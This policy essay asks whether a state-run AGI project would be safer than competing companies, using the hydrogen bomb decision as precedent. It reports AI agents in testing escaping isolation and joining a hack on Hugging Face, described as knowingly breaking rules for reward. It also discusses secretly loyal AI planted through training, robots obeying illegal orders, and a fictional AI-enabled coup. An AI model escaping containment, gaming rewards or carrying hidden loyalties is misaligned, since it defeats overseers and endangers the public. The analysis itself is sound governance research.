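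Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) lists "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material" among the act's purposes. In 1947 a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army. On paper, power was carefully divided, with a committee of scientists and engineers advising the commission and a Joint Committee of senators and representatives overseeing it.

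The US government's monopoly on civilian nuclear technology loosened over time. Companies could own reactors under licence from 1954, and a 1964 law let them own the fuel. That law left the government's regulatory powers intact, according to legal notes reprinted by CustomsMobile. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s and moved its weapons work into what became the Energy Department, where contractors still run the laboratories. Every president has kept authority over nuclear weapons.

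### The hydrogen bomb

The commission's division of power faced its hardest test after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Physicists had studied the idea since 1942, but Truman apparently first heard of it in early October 1949, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. He made his decision on the programme less than four months later.

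The commission asked its advisers whether a Super would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs, and how many scientists and how much material it would require. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the advisory committee. Eight of its nine members met in Washington at the end of October. They heard from military leaders who had not decided how they would use the weapon. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought its main value was psychological.

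Nobody at the General Advisory Committee (1949) meeting would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The members had technical doubts, since only a full test could show whether a design worked, but they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years. They objected more to the bomb's power, which would be limited only by the size of what could carry it and would destroy hundreds of square miles at a time.

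Six of the members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted renunciation to depend on a Soviet pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a Soviet test, and that American atomic bombs were enough for retaliation.

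The committee's advice had weaknesses. Galison and Bernstein (1989) point out in *In Any Light* that most of the committee had supported a slow programme since 1947 and never explained why they turned against it just as others wanted to speed it up. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He later credited Conant with changing his mind. Fermi and Rabi did not explain why America would need the weapon if the Soviets built it, given that atomic bombs were supposed to be enough.

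The Atomic Energy Commission would ordinarily have decided itself whether to develop a new weapon, after consulting the Pentagon. But its chairman, David Lilienthal, referred the decision on the hydrogen bomb to President Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum sent on November 9. The commissioners thought the implications were too large for them, and they expected the Joint Committee to act within weeks. Lilienthal and two others opposed developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control first, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the Pentagon agreed.

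Others could reach the president more directly. Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the Joint Committee, had heard from Edward Teller, the physicist who most wanted the Super, and from enthusiasts at Los Alamos and Berkeley. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, the longest letter he had ever sent Truman, he asked why the advisers singled out the Super if it could do no more than existing bombs. The advisers could have answered that a weapon may be both militarily unnecessary and morally worse, if most of its extra force would fall on civilians. McMahon also saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that caused the same damage.

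Strauss, who had been outvoted in the commission, wrote directly to Truman on November 25. His *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) no longer suggested approaching Moscow first and recommended developing the bomb at the highest priority, subject to the views of the Pentagon and the State Department. The commission had warned that perhaps ten of these bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss now had studies that put the number at many hundreds.

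The Joint Chiefs wrote papers in November and January. In the second, they argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the weapon, and Truman said the paper "made a lot of sense". The advisers had a weaker position. Rabi later regretted that they had gone home straight after their meeting. Oppenheimer planned to appeal to Truman in person but gave up after he failed to persuade Dean Acheson, the secretary of state.

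Secrecy further weakened the opponents. After the Washington Post reported on the Super in November, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. Most of the leading opponents were government advisers, so they could not campaign publicly, while the senators who wanted the bomb could. By late January Lilienthal was the only commissioner who still firmly opposed the bomb.

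Truman had asked Lilienthal, Acheson and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, to advise him. They met once in December and not again until January 31, 1950, when even Lilienthal reluctantly signed a recommendation to go ahead. Acheson had wanted it to advise Truman to put off any decision about production, but dropped this when Johnson objected. Truman approved the recommendation that day in a seven-minute meeting.

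Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) told the public only that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. He privately ordered the commission and the Pentagon to set the programme's scale and pace together, as the acting defence secretary William Foster recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. On March 10 he secretly approved preparations for production, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. By then he had learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. Strauss told the FBI's director that the case would make other scientists careful about what they said in public.

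Robert Bacher, a physicist and former commissioner, suggested that an open debate might have changed the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, but Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable. A poll at the time found 73% in favour of building the bomb and 18% against. The same poll found the public almost evenly split on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviets first, an idea that Fermi, Rabi, Dean and, for a while, Strauss supported. Secrecy therefore may not have changed the decision to build the bomb, but it probably made it easier for Truman to go ahead without trying to negotiate.

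The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged years later that the overruled advisers had been basically correct. But Oppenheimer was probably wrong when he told a colleague that the Soviets would not build the bomb if the Americans didn't, since Soviet physicists were already working on one. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable design in 1955.

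The state monopoly also limited what dissenting scientists could do afterwards. They could not build a safer version for a rival employer, so they could only refuse to work or argue from inside. Rabi anticipated this at the October meeting, where he said the only question was who would be willing to join. Hans Bethe, one of the country's leading physicists, stayed out at first but joined after the Korean War began. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the bomb counted against him.

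### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 1942 only a government would pay for an atomic bomb. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) calculated that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of American output at their peak, or roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. They assumed private investors could not fund an AGI project on that scale. By 2025 analysts expected the big cloud companies to spend almost four times that annual amount on infrastructure in one year. A government that took over AI would face investors who wanted their companies back, as the railroads' owners did, and replacing their money would be expensive.

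Truman also did not have to consider lost sales or foreign buyers, because the advisory committee foresaw no use for the hydrogen bomb outside war. Frontier AI developers sell to companies and governments all over the world, so Intelsat is a better comparison on this point. Its foreign members gradually negotiated an end to American control. But they had few other ways to put a satellite into orbit in the 1960s, whereas a customer who dislikes American control of AI can already download a Chinese model.

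Because model weights can be copied, both halves of the comparison are less reliable. The government gave up control of the railroads when it returned them, but it could sell its shares in an AI developer and keep a copy of the weights, so its control might continue after it formally ended. Theft would also matter more. Fuchs gave the Soviets valuable information, but they still had to build reactors and factories, while a spy who stole a model's weights would have a finished product that needed only chips.

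AI developers release new models every few months and change their training and instructions in between, so officials could not put AI to a president as a single question, as they could with the finished bomb. Most of these changes would never reach the White House. Under state ownership, the people who understand the systems would probably decide on them, as DuPont's engineers decided the number of fuel channels at Hanford. The hydrogen bomb decision is a closer guide to the few choices that could reach a president, such as whether to pause development or let a model command weapons.

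## Would one state-run project be safer than several private ones?

Merging the leading American developers into one state-run project would probably weaken the commercial race between them, but it might intensify the race with China. It would also put the most valuable secrets in AI behind a single set of defences. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who weighed these effects in a 2024 research note for Forethought, worry most about a third effect, the concentration of power. Racing and security matter more, though, to whether people could control the AI and keep it out of the wrong hands. These effects come from the merger, so a government that bought three companies and left them competing would cause few of them.

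### Racing between American companies

A developer with close rivals has reason to build each new capability first and to cut whatever slows it down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that building AGI without much regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. The developers most willing to skip precautions may therefore get there first. Even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them can then decide for everyone. A merger would remove this problem among the companies that joined.

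A merger would also leave fewer developers that could lose control of a superintelligent system. If four developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single project with the same risk as each developer. Supporters add that governments tend to be more patient than companies. But four developers that train their models in similar ways would probably fail in similar ways, so a merger would reduce the risk by less than 14 percentage points. The single project might also run a higher risk than any one company, since it would have more computing power and no rival able to spot its mistakes. And a merger would leave out Chinese developers, who add to the total risk.

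Forethought expects a single project to improve safety less than it might first seem to. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies reasons to examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and sell safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

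Events in 2026 lend some support to both sides. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite this case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break their rules in pursuit of reward. The problem probably isn't confined to OpenAI, because in December all six companies in the White House accord agreed to check that their models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Each additional developer that runs such agents adds another place where they can escape.

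The way the attack became public is an argument for keeping several developers. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face was free to publish, and METR could investigate, whereas a state-run project could have classified the incident. Amazon, which competes with Anthropic, reportedly warned officials about Fable 5, but the public never learned how serious the problem was. In these two cases, the victim and the independent investigators did more than a competitor to inform the public. A state-run project could also admit independent investigators, though it could exclude them more easily.

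Close competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if it stops alone. OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the department, which suggests that a big customer can replace one leading model with another very quickly. Anthropic has still delayed training its next flagship model, so a company can pause despite competition, but probably not for long unless the others pause too.

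### A lead long enough to pause

Forethought reasons that the further the United States is ahead of China, the less it has to race. Speeding up now could therefore mean less racing later, because a country with a large lead can pause. A single project would have all the computing power of the merged companies, which might lengthen the American lead. The best time to use that lead to pause would be between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens humanity's survival and safety work is most valuable.

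In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says he thinks a US lead over China of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He thinks the risk of self-destruction is greatest in a neck-and-neck race, because China might skip safety precautions and the United States would have to rush to avoid losing.

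A merger might not lengthen the lead, though. China could respond by merging its own developers, possibly faster and more efficiently. A merged American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also try to slow it down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even with a longer lead, Washington might refuse to pause, because stopping would be politically hard if it had justified the project by the need to beat China. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race between the two countries.

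How much China would speed up depends partly on how hard it is already racing. Rendall and colleagues see little sign, at least in public, that China is racing to superintelligence, and they don't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They suggest that the idea of a race comes mostly from Americans, including technology companies with an interest in promoting it. If they are right, China has a lot of room to speed up, and an American national project would give it a reason to do so.

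Harris and Harris think the race to superintelligence has already begun. They point to Chinese infrastructure plans worth roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for local prices, as a possible first step towards a national superintelligence strategy. But analysts expected American cloud companies to spend more than that in 2025 alone, and that spending can be explained without a national project. China's plans are consistent with a race to superintelligence, but also with ordinary industrial policy.

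Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington would use a lead for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, that it could then get Beijing to accept American safety rules, and that American leaders would want such rules. The Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. The December commitments also give reason for doubt, since they don't let officials stop a training run. Under a state monopoly, a president who saw no need for a pause could overrule managers who wanted one, while today a worried company can at least delay its own model.

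### Guarding the weights

The strongest case for a state-run project is probably security, because a thief can copy a model's weights. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's estimate that, even after a crash security programme by private companies, China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the probability of theft below 10%. This is one unnamed person's judgment, but the necessary measures make it plausible. They include data centres with no connection to outside networks, researchers who work in secure rooms and have limited freedom to leave, and approval from several people before anyone runs code. The computers that serve a model to users would need the same protection as the ones that train it.

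Forethought accepts that one project would be easier to defend, since it would have fewer systems to protect and more money and government expertise to protect them. But a single project would be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier, before the defences were ready. If it grew very large, it could have more weak points than the separate companies, because every building and employee is a possible way in. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to stop thieves with fewer resources than to stop China. That would still help, since a terrorist group with a model's weights could remove its safeguards.

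Much of Aschenbrenner's argument supports common rules better than it supports a merger. He argues that no company wants to tighten security alone, because a company whose precautions slow it down by 10% may lose to its rivals, but that the country would be much better off if every company accepted the delay than if China stole everything. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he guessed that the company's leaders expected only a minor penalty for bad security, while good security could make them lose the race. Large penalties and one standard for every company would change those incentives without a merger.

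Some people are already trying to secure the companies separately. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a task force of around 40 people from across the industry. They want American developers to be able to reach security level 5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states, within three years. That may be too slow if AGI is close, and developers that are able to reach the level might still not do so.

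A state-run project would also inherit many of today's weaknesses. Harris and Harris support such a project, but warn that building it from existing parts could give China hidden access to its data centres. They also note that many researchers at American developers are Chinese citizens, whom Beijing could pressure through their families. Moving them into a government building would not remove that pressure, and excluding them would deprive the project of a lot of talent. Governments also don't always keep their own secrets. For example, foreign hackers once stole 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

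Strict security also uses up part of the lead it protects. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, warns that defences good enough to stop a state would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else. A project with this level of security would need some of its extra time just to make up for the slower safety work.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project might be dangerous because it was well ahead and well guarded. They consider what a rival would do if the two assumptions behind a national race were true, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

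A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would treat the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres with hackers or conventional weapons before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger, and none of them helps the case for racing:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States has no reason to race.
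- The United States might hide its progress, but a project this large is very hard to hide.
- China might think it could win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to pause.

Security leads to the same problem, because if spies can get in, China keeps pace by stealing the project's work, and if they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, which would make a single strike more effective. Anyone who hopes that a long lead would allow a pause faces a serious difficulty, because the lead itself would frighten China.

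Katzke and Futerman argue that racing also raises the risk of losing control of AI. If AI improved slowly, rivals could catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement. Researchers would then have the least time to work out how to control the system, and if they failed, it would be stronger than the world's armies.

The argument may overstate the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal. They think war would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A declared national project would also look more threatening than companies selling chatbots and coding tools. But Harris and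 Harris are probably right that a private company on the verge of superintelligence would provoke China too, so leaving AI in private hands does not remove the danger.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will.

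The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a country would do better to hold back only if it thought the other side was more likely than not to do the same. If it were above 10, racing would always be better and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A president who expected to win without a war and to keep control of the AI might well put it above 10. Katzke and Futerman think that would be a mistake, but the president would still act on that estimate.

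Another of their examples shows what an agreement would have to achieve. Suppose American officials see a 10% risk of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider as bad as losing control. They will build it. If inspections reduced the chance of China building it to less than 10%, they would stop. A national project that made China speed up would raise that chance.

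Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because the necessary data centres are huge and easy to see. They admit that inspections would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power. They also assume that a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, when the companies trying to build superintelligence sell their best models to businesses around the world.

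*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study the same choice. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, reports that racing is not always a country's best strategy and that a moratorium serves the country's own interest under certain conditions. The summary leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

### What would change the verdict

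Forethought is unsure whether a single Western project would be good or bad overall, but argues against being very confident that it would be good. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought says this could be wrong if it were possible to secure one project but not several, if regulation failed to slow the companies, or if China lacked the chips to respond, which would leave the United States with a longer lead. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

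But people who think the risk is much higher don't necessarily favour a national project. Barnett and Scher (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built soon to escape human control by default. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they use their own judgment to rate four scenarios on four risks.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
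|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, lightly regulated | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, a national project does better than private companies only on misuse, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. It does worse on war and lock-in. Barnett and Scher consider both scenarios unacceptable and want governments to build the ability to halt AI development worldwide.

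The table has no row for several private companies under strict rules, the alternative Forethought has in mind. Such rules would have to bind every developer equally, or the careful ones would lose ground. They would need to cover security as well as safety, and models that a company uses only for its own research as well as those it sells. Forethought suggests requiring developers to get a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable model. That would give the companies some of the benefit of a merger, since none could gain by rushing ahead without permission. It would not solve the problem with China, because slowing every American developer would also shorten the American lead.

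The United States has no such rules at the end of 2026, only voluntary arrangements. Forethought notes that either arrangement would work well only if the government did its job well. It is therefore unfair to compare a well-run national project with the companies as they are now, though someone making that comparison could reasonably prefer the project. A government that cannot regulate a handful of companies may not run one project any more safely.

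## Who would decide what is locked in if the state took over?

A state-run project, meaning a single AGI programme under one government's direct authority, would give the president and a few appointees formal control over almost every AI decision that could become very hard to reverse. Today the leaders of several competing companies make most of these decisions. Soft nationalization falls between these two arrangements, and so far it has made American officials better able to stop companies than to direct them. A state-run project would shift control over some decisions much more than others.

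### Six decisions

Each frontier developer writes its own model specification. Its leaders could write it to favour themselves, but customers might notice and move to a rival. Soft nationalization gives officials some influence over what the specification contains. The Pentagon can already exclude a supplier over restrictions the supplier trains into its models. The Federal Trade Commission intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their products a deceptive practice, according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* That could affect what public models say about politics.

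In a state-run project, the governing board would by default have the final say over the AI's specification, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The board could change the text and decide unclear cases, and the power to decide unclear cases may matter more. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how an AI might handle a case its specification doesn't settle. If the AI infers what the specification's writers meant, they gain a power that isn't visible in the document. If it predicts what an appointed committee would decide, the committee could use the AI to take over. If it relies on its own reading, it might act on a loophole nobody anticipated.

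In a state-run project, one board could write the rules, interpret them and give the orders, three powers that the US Constitution keeps apart. Courts also interpret unclear rules, but soldiers would probably ignore a Supreme Court that claimed the right to run the country. AI systems trained to defer to a board might obey it if it made the same claim.

Companies mostly sell access to anyone who pays, except for models they consider too dangerous. Officials showed with Fable 5 that they could interrupt access to a single model. In a state-run project, officials would choose the users from the start, and a business or foreign government they turned down would have no other American supplier.

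Nobody can currently pause all American frontier AI development. According to Ya Libnan, Altman and Brockman argued in November for shared limits on how smart superintelligence may get relative to humans, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. The companies would have to agree on those limits, or Congress would have to pass a law. The head of a state-run project could adopt them in a day, and could drop them just as quickly if China seemed close.

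When companies compete, the one most willing to publish its model weights decides for everyone, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A state-run project could prevent this in the United States, though not in China. The officials running it would also decide what the public learns about a model's discoveries. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Because intelligence agencies break codes, officials in charge of the same models might have preferred to keep the discovery secret.

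A private supplier can refuse a military use, and the Pentagon can then find another supplier. Soft nationalization makes refusing harder. A state-run project would have no private supplier that could refuse, so the president and the defence secretary would decide, within whatever limits the law sets.

Officials have the least influence over how a model helps build its successor. A company's leaders and researchers decide this, often for models they haven't released, and the June executive order covers only models close to release. A state-run project would give officials the right to inspect this work, but they would still depend on the project's technical managers to tell them which of thousands of small changes mattered.

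| Decision | Several private companies | Soft nationalization | State-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and obedience | Each company's leaders, under some pressure from customers | Company leaders, under pressure from government buyers and regulators | The project's board, and whoever appoints it |
| Access | Each company, with a strong reason to sell widely | Companies, unless officials object | Officials |
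| Pace | Each company, limited by its rivals | Companies; officials can delay a release or press for speed | The president, with an eye on China |
| Release, including weights | The company most willing to publish | Companies, unless officials object | Officials |
| Military use | The Pentagon and any willing supplier | The same, with a higher price for refusing | The president and the defence secretary |
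| Next generation of models | Company leaders and researchers | Company leaders and researchers | Technical managers in practice, officials on paper |

### How a merger concentrates power

Forethought's main objection to a single Western project is that it would concentrate power, partly by eliminating rivals. A merged project would inherit the computing power, money and staff of the companies it absorbed. It would also lose competitors who understand the technology well enough to spot wrongdoing and would gain from exposing it. And it would have less reason to show that its models serve their users, because those users would have no alternative.

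Access to the best models would narrow under state control because the project wouldn't have to compete for customers. Developers already use new models internally for months before selling them. Once AI speeds up AI research, a few months' lead could make insiders far more capable than everyone else. Access could also narrow inside the project. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but if AI systems took over the research, a few senior people could keep the models for themselves and cite security as the reason.

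The president also has limited time, so the White House can't follow half a dozen companies closely, but it could follow one project very closely. The project would gain things that companies lack, such as intelligence reports and the backing of the state's coercive powers. The government and the project would become less independent of each other, and so less able to check each other. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court in 2026, whereas the director of a state-run project would probably take a disagreement to the president, who could fire him.

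Soft nationalization produces a weaker version of this. The White House task force set deadlines for six companies at a single meeting in December, so the same few officials already deal with all of them. But each company still has its own models, lawyers and reasons to object.

A merger would concentrate power less if one company were already about to pull far ahead than if six would otherwise stay close together. The merged project could have rules that limit its power, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that such rules would be as robust as competition. Officials may lose nothing by abandoning a rule, whereas a company that stops competing loses its customers.

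### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group. Soldiers can carry one out in a day, or a head of state can do it over years by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists, as in Venezuela. Forethought reports more than 200 successful coups by force between 1950 and 2010, though they are rare in established democracies.

On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* and said that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that other soldiers support it. A tenth of the army might be enough, if it seized the right buildings and everyone else kept quiet because they were unsure of each other. The usual obstacle, he said, is that the plotters still need many people to take part or look away, and American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution.

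Advanced AI could remove that obstacle by replacing the people whose cooperation a leader needs. In their April 2025 paper, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that outperforms top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The systems of the time were far from that level. AI has since become much better at hacking, but no army has replaced its soldiers with robots. The paper describes three routes, and state control affects each one differently.

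An AI system with **singular loyalty** openly puts one leader or office above the law. Presidents are well placed to get one because they already command the armed forces. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military facing a powerful rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots obey illegal orders in some situations. Davidson isn't confident that current American law would forbid an army of robots that simply obeyed the president. The framers clearly wanted to limit presidential control of the military, but the Constitution doesn't address machines.

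State control raises this risk. Companies are already in a weak position against a president who demands models without safeguards, because he can turn to a competitor, as the Pentagon did after its break with Anthropic. Still, Anthropic's refusal became public and led to a ruling against the government in one court. If the director of a state-run project refused, the president could replace him. Soft nationalization also raises the risk, but by a smaller amount, mainly because it makes companies more afraid to refuse.

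**Secret loyalty.** A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its users while it advances somebody else's interests. Company executives are best placed to create one because they control the training. A chief executive with obedient AI researchers could have them make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could do the same to the next, and the army could eventually buy weapons that these systems had designed.

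Davidson sees serious practical obstacles. Somebody might invent a better test years later and run it on the stored weights, or find the training records. Armed forces also use many different AI systems, and contractors might notice flaws in the designs. An executive might therefore decide that the chance of getting caught was too high.

Government inspectors who could examine the code, training data and logs would make a secret loyalty harder to hide. Soft nationalization could therefore lower the risk, but only if officials saw much more than they would under the June order. That order lets them see only a finished model shortly before release.

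A single state-run project could have those inspectors and still be more dangerous, because it would have no rival. It would know far more than anyone else about how to create and detect secret loyalties, and if it used its own AI systems for the audit, they might share the loyalty. The whole government would also depend on one supplier. Davidson thinks two separate developers would provide much of the protection. For example, one developer's AI could operate a military robot and the other's could shut it down. The merger would therefore probably raise this risk, but state ownership would not have to if two developers stayed separate.

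If AI systems built by a state-run project were secretly loyal to one person, that person might not be the president. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a Project Prometheus, in which the US government centralizes AI development in 2030 under a director called Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them build a hidden loyalty into all later systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates a real difficulty, that a president who nationalizes AI still has to trust the person who runs the project.

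A few people could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than everyone else's. They could use it to plan election campaigns, find gaps in constitutional safeguards, hack the army's robots or design weapons in secret. Company leaders have such access by default, while officials have to intervene to get it. When officials test a model before release, they reduce the company's advantage because they also learn what the model can do.

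A state-run project raises this risk most clearly of the three. No competitor would have similar models, and the project would have no commercial reason to sell its own. The security measures that make a single project attractive would add to the risk, because keeping the best models in a guarded building for a few cleared people protects them from Chinese spies but also keeps them from nearly every American who might object to how officials use them. In another Forethought scenario, only the president and a few senior officials have the strongest hacking tools, and the president uses them against his own army's robots after the legislature opposes him.

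The three routes reinforce each other. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant adviser could ask how to get Congress to approve loyal robots, and a project director with openly obedient AI researchers could use them to plant a secret loyalty.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reached it partly by multiplying the probabilities of two uncertain steps, roughly 40% each, and wondered whether it should be higher because either a company or a president could try. He concedes that a carefully designed central project could make a coup less likely than it is under today's weak rules, though he thinks several well-regulated companies would be safer still. But the design would have to be very good, and he and Hadshar said in their note on a single Western project that they had seen no plan that came close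 to being robust enough.

### Who gains a say and who loses one

**Intelligence agencies** would probably gain the most influence. The director of national intelligence already heads the White House task force, but Trump could abolish it at any time. In a state-run project, the agencies would have a permanent role. They would vet the staff, guard the model weights and be among the first to use new models. They would also tell the president how close China was, and China's progress is the main argument for going faster and sharing less.

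**Congress** would gain formal power. It has little say over private developers unless it passes a law, and it has passed none since Amodei's first call for oversight in September. A state-run project would probably need money from Congress, and senators could vote on the project's leaders. But few members would be allowed to know much about the project. For covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders, and he might well want a similar limit for the most sensitive AI work. If private investors paid for the computing, as Harris and Harris propose, Congress would also lose much of its power over the project's budget.

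Soft nationalization has mostly bypassed Congress, because officials rely on contracts, export controls and threats. That could change in January. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the companies' conduct over the past two years. The companies would then have to try to please two branches of government that want different things, which might give them more room to refuse either.

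**Courts** would lose influence, mainly because few cases would reach them. Judge Lin could examine the Pentagon's motives because Anthropic was a separate company with its own lawyers and a reason to sue. A state-run project would not sue the government over its own model specification, and most citizens would struggle to show that the specification had harmed them personally, as federal courts require. The government can also withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would endanger national security, a privilege the Supreme Court recognized in 1953.

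Soft nationalization already makes judicial review difficult. The Cato Institute slightly overstates the problem when it argues that the executive can pull a model from the market without publishing its reasons, leaving the company nothing to challenge in court. Anthropic got a hearing in two courts and won most of its case in one. The argument is closer to the truth for export controls, because the 2018 law exempts decisions made under it from much of the usual judicial review. Emil Michael, who helps lead the White House force, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

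Voters would gain a formal say, since they elect the president but not the heads of AI companies. But a presidential election covers hundreds of issues at once, and voters can't judge decisions that officials keep secret. The government might also come to need voters less. Some governments funded by oil revenue neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and Forethought worries that governments funded by AI revenue could do the same.

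Investors would lose most of their influence, whether or not the state compensated them. This would affect the public too, because investors want companies to sell widely, which partly matches the public's interests. Customers would lose the ability to switch providers, which is most of the power they have. A hospital that dislikes how one company's model handles patient data can now buy a different one, but under a single national project it could only complain or do without.

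**Allied governments** would lose out unless the project gave them a vote, as the plan modelled on Intelsat would. American companies currently compete for foreign customers, which keeps prices down. Davidson argues that a leader with total control could charge foreigners extortionate prices, because they would have no other source of powerful AI. He describes this as a result of a coup, but an elected president with a single project could legally do a milder version. Chinese models would limit prices only while they were good enough to replace American ones.

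**Staff** stand to lose the most, because much of their power comes from being able to leave or speak out. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within a week. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested, the company decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Employees don't always use this power for safety, but the leaders of a frontier developer can't ignore people whom rivals would readily hire.

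If the country had only one frontier project, American researchers who resigned would have to give up frontier work or leave the country. Federal employees cannot legally strike. A contractor's staff could, but the government would probably treat a strike as a national security problem.

Employees would find it much harder to speak out. Just before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei then confirmed part of the report. In a classified project, telling a journalist how dangerous an unreleased model was could be a crime.

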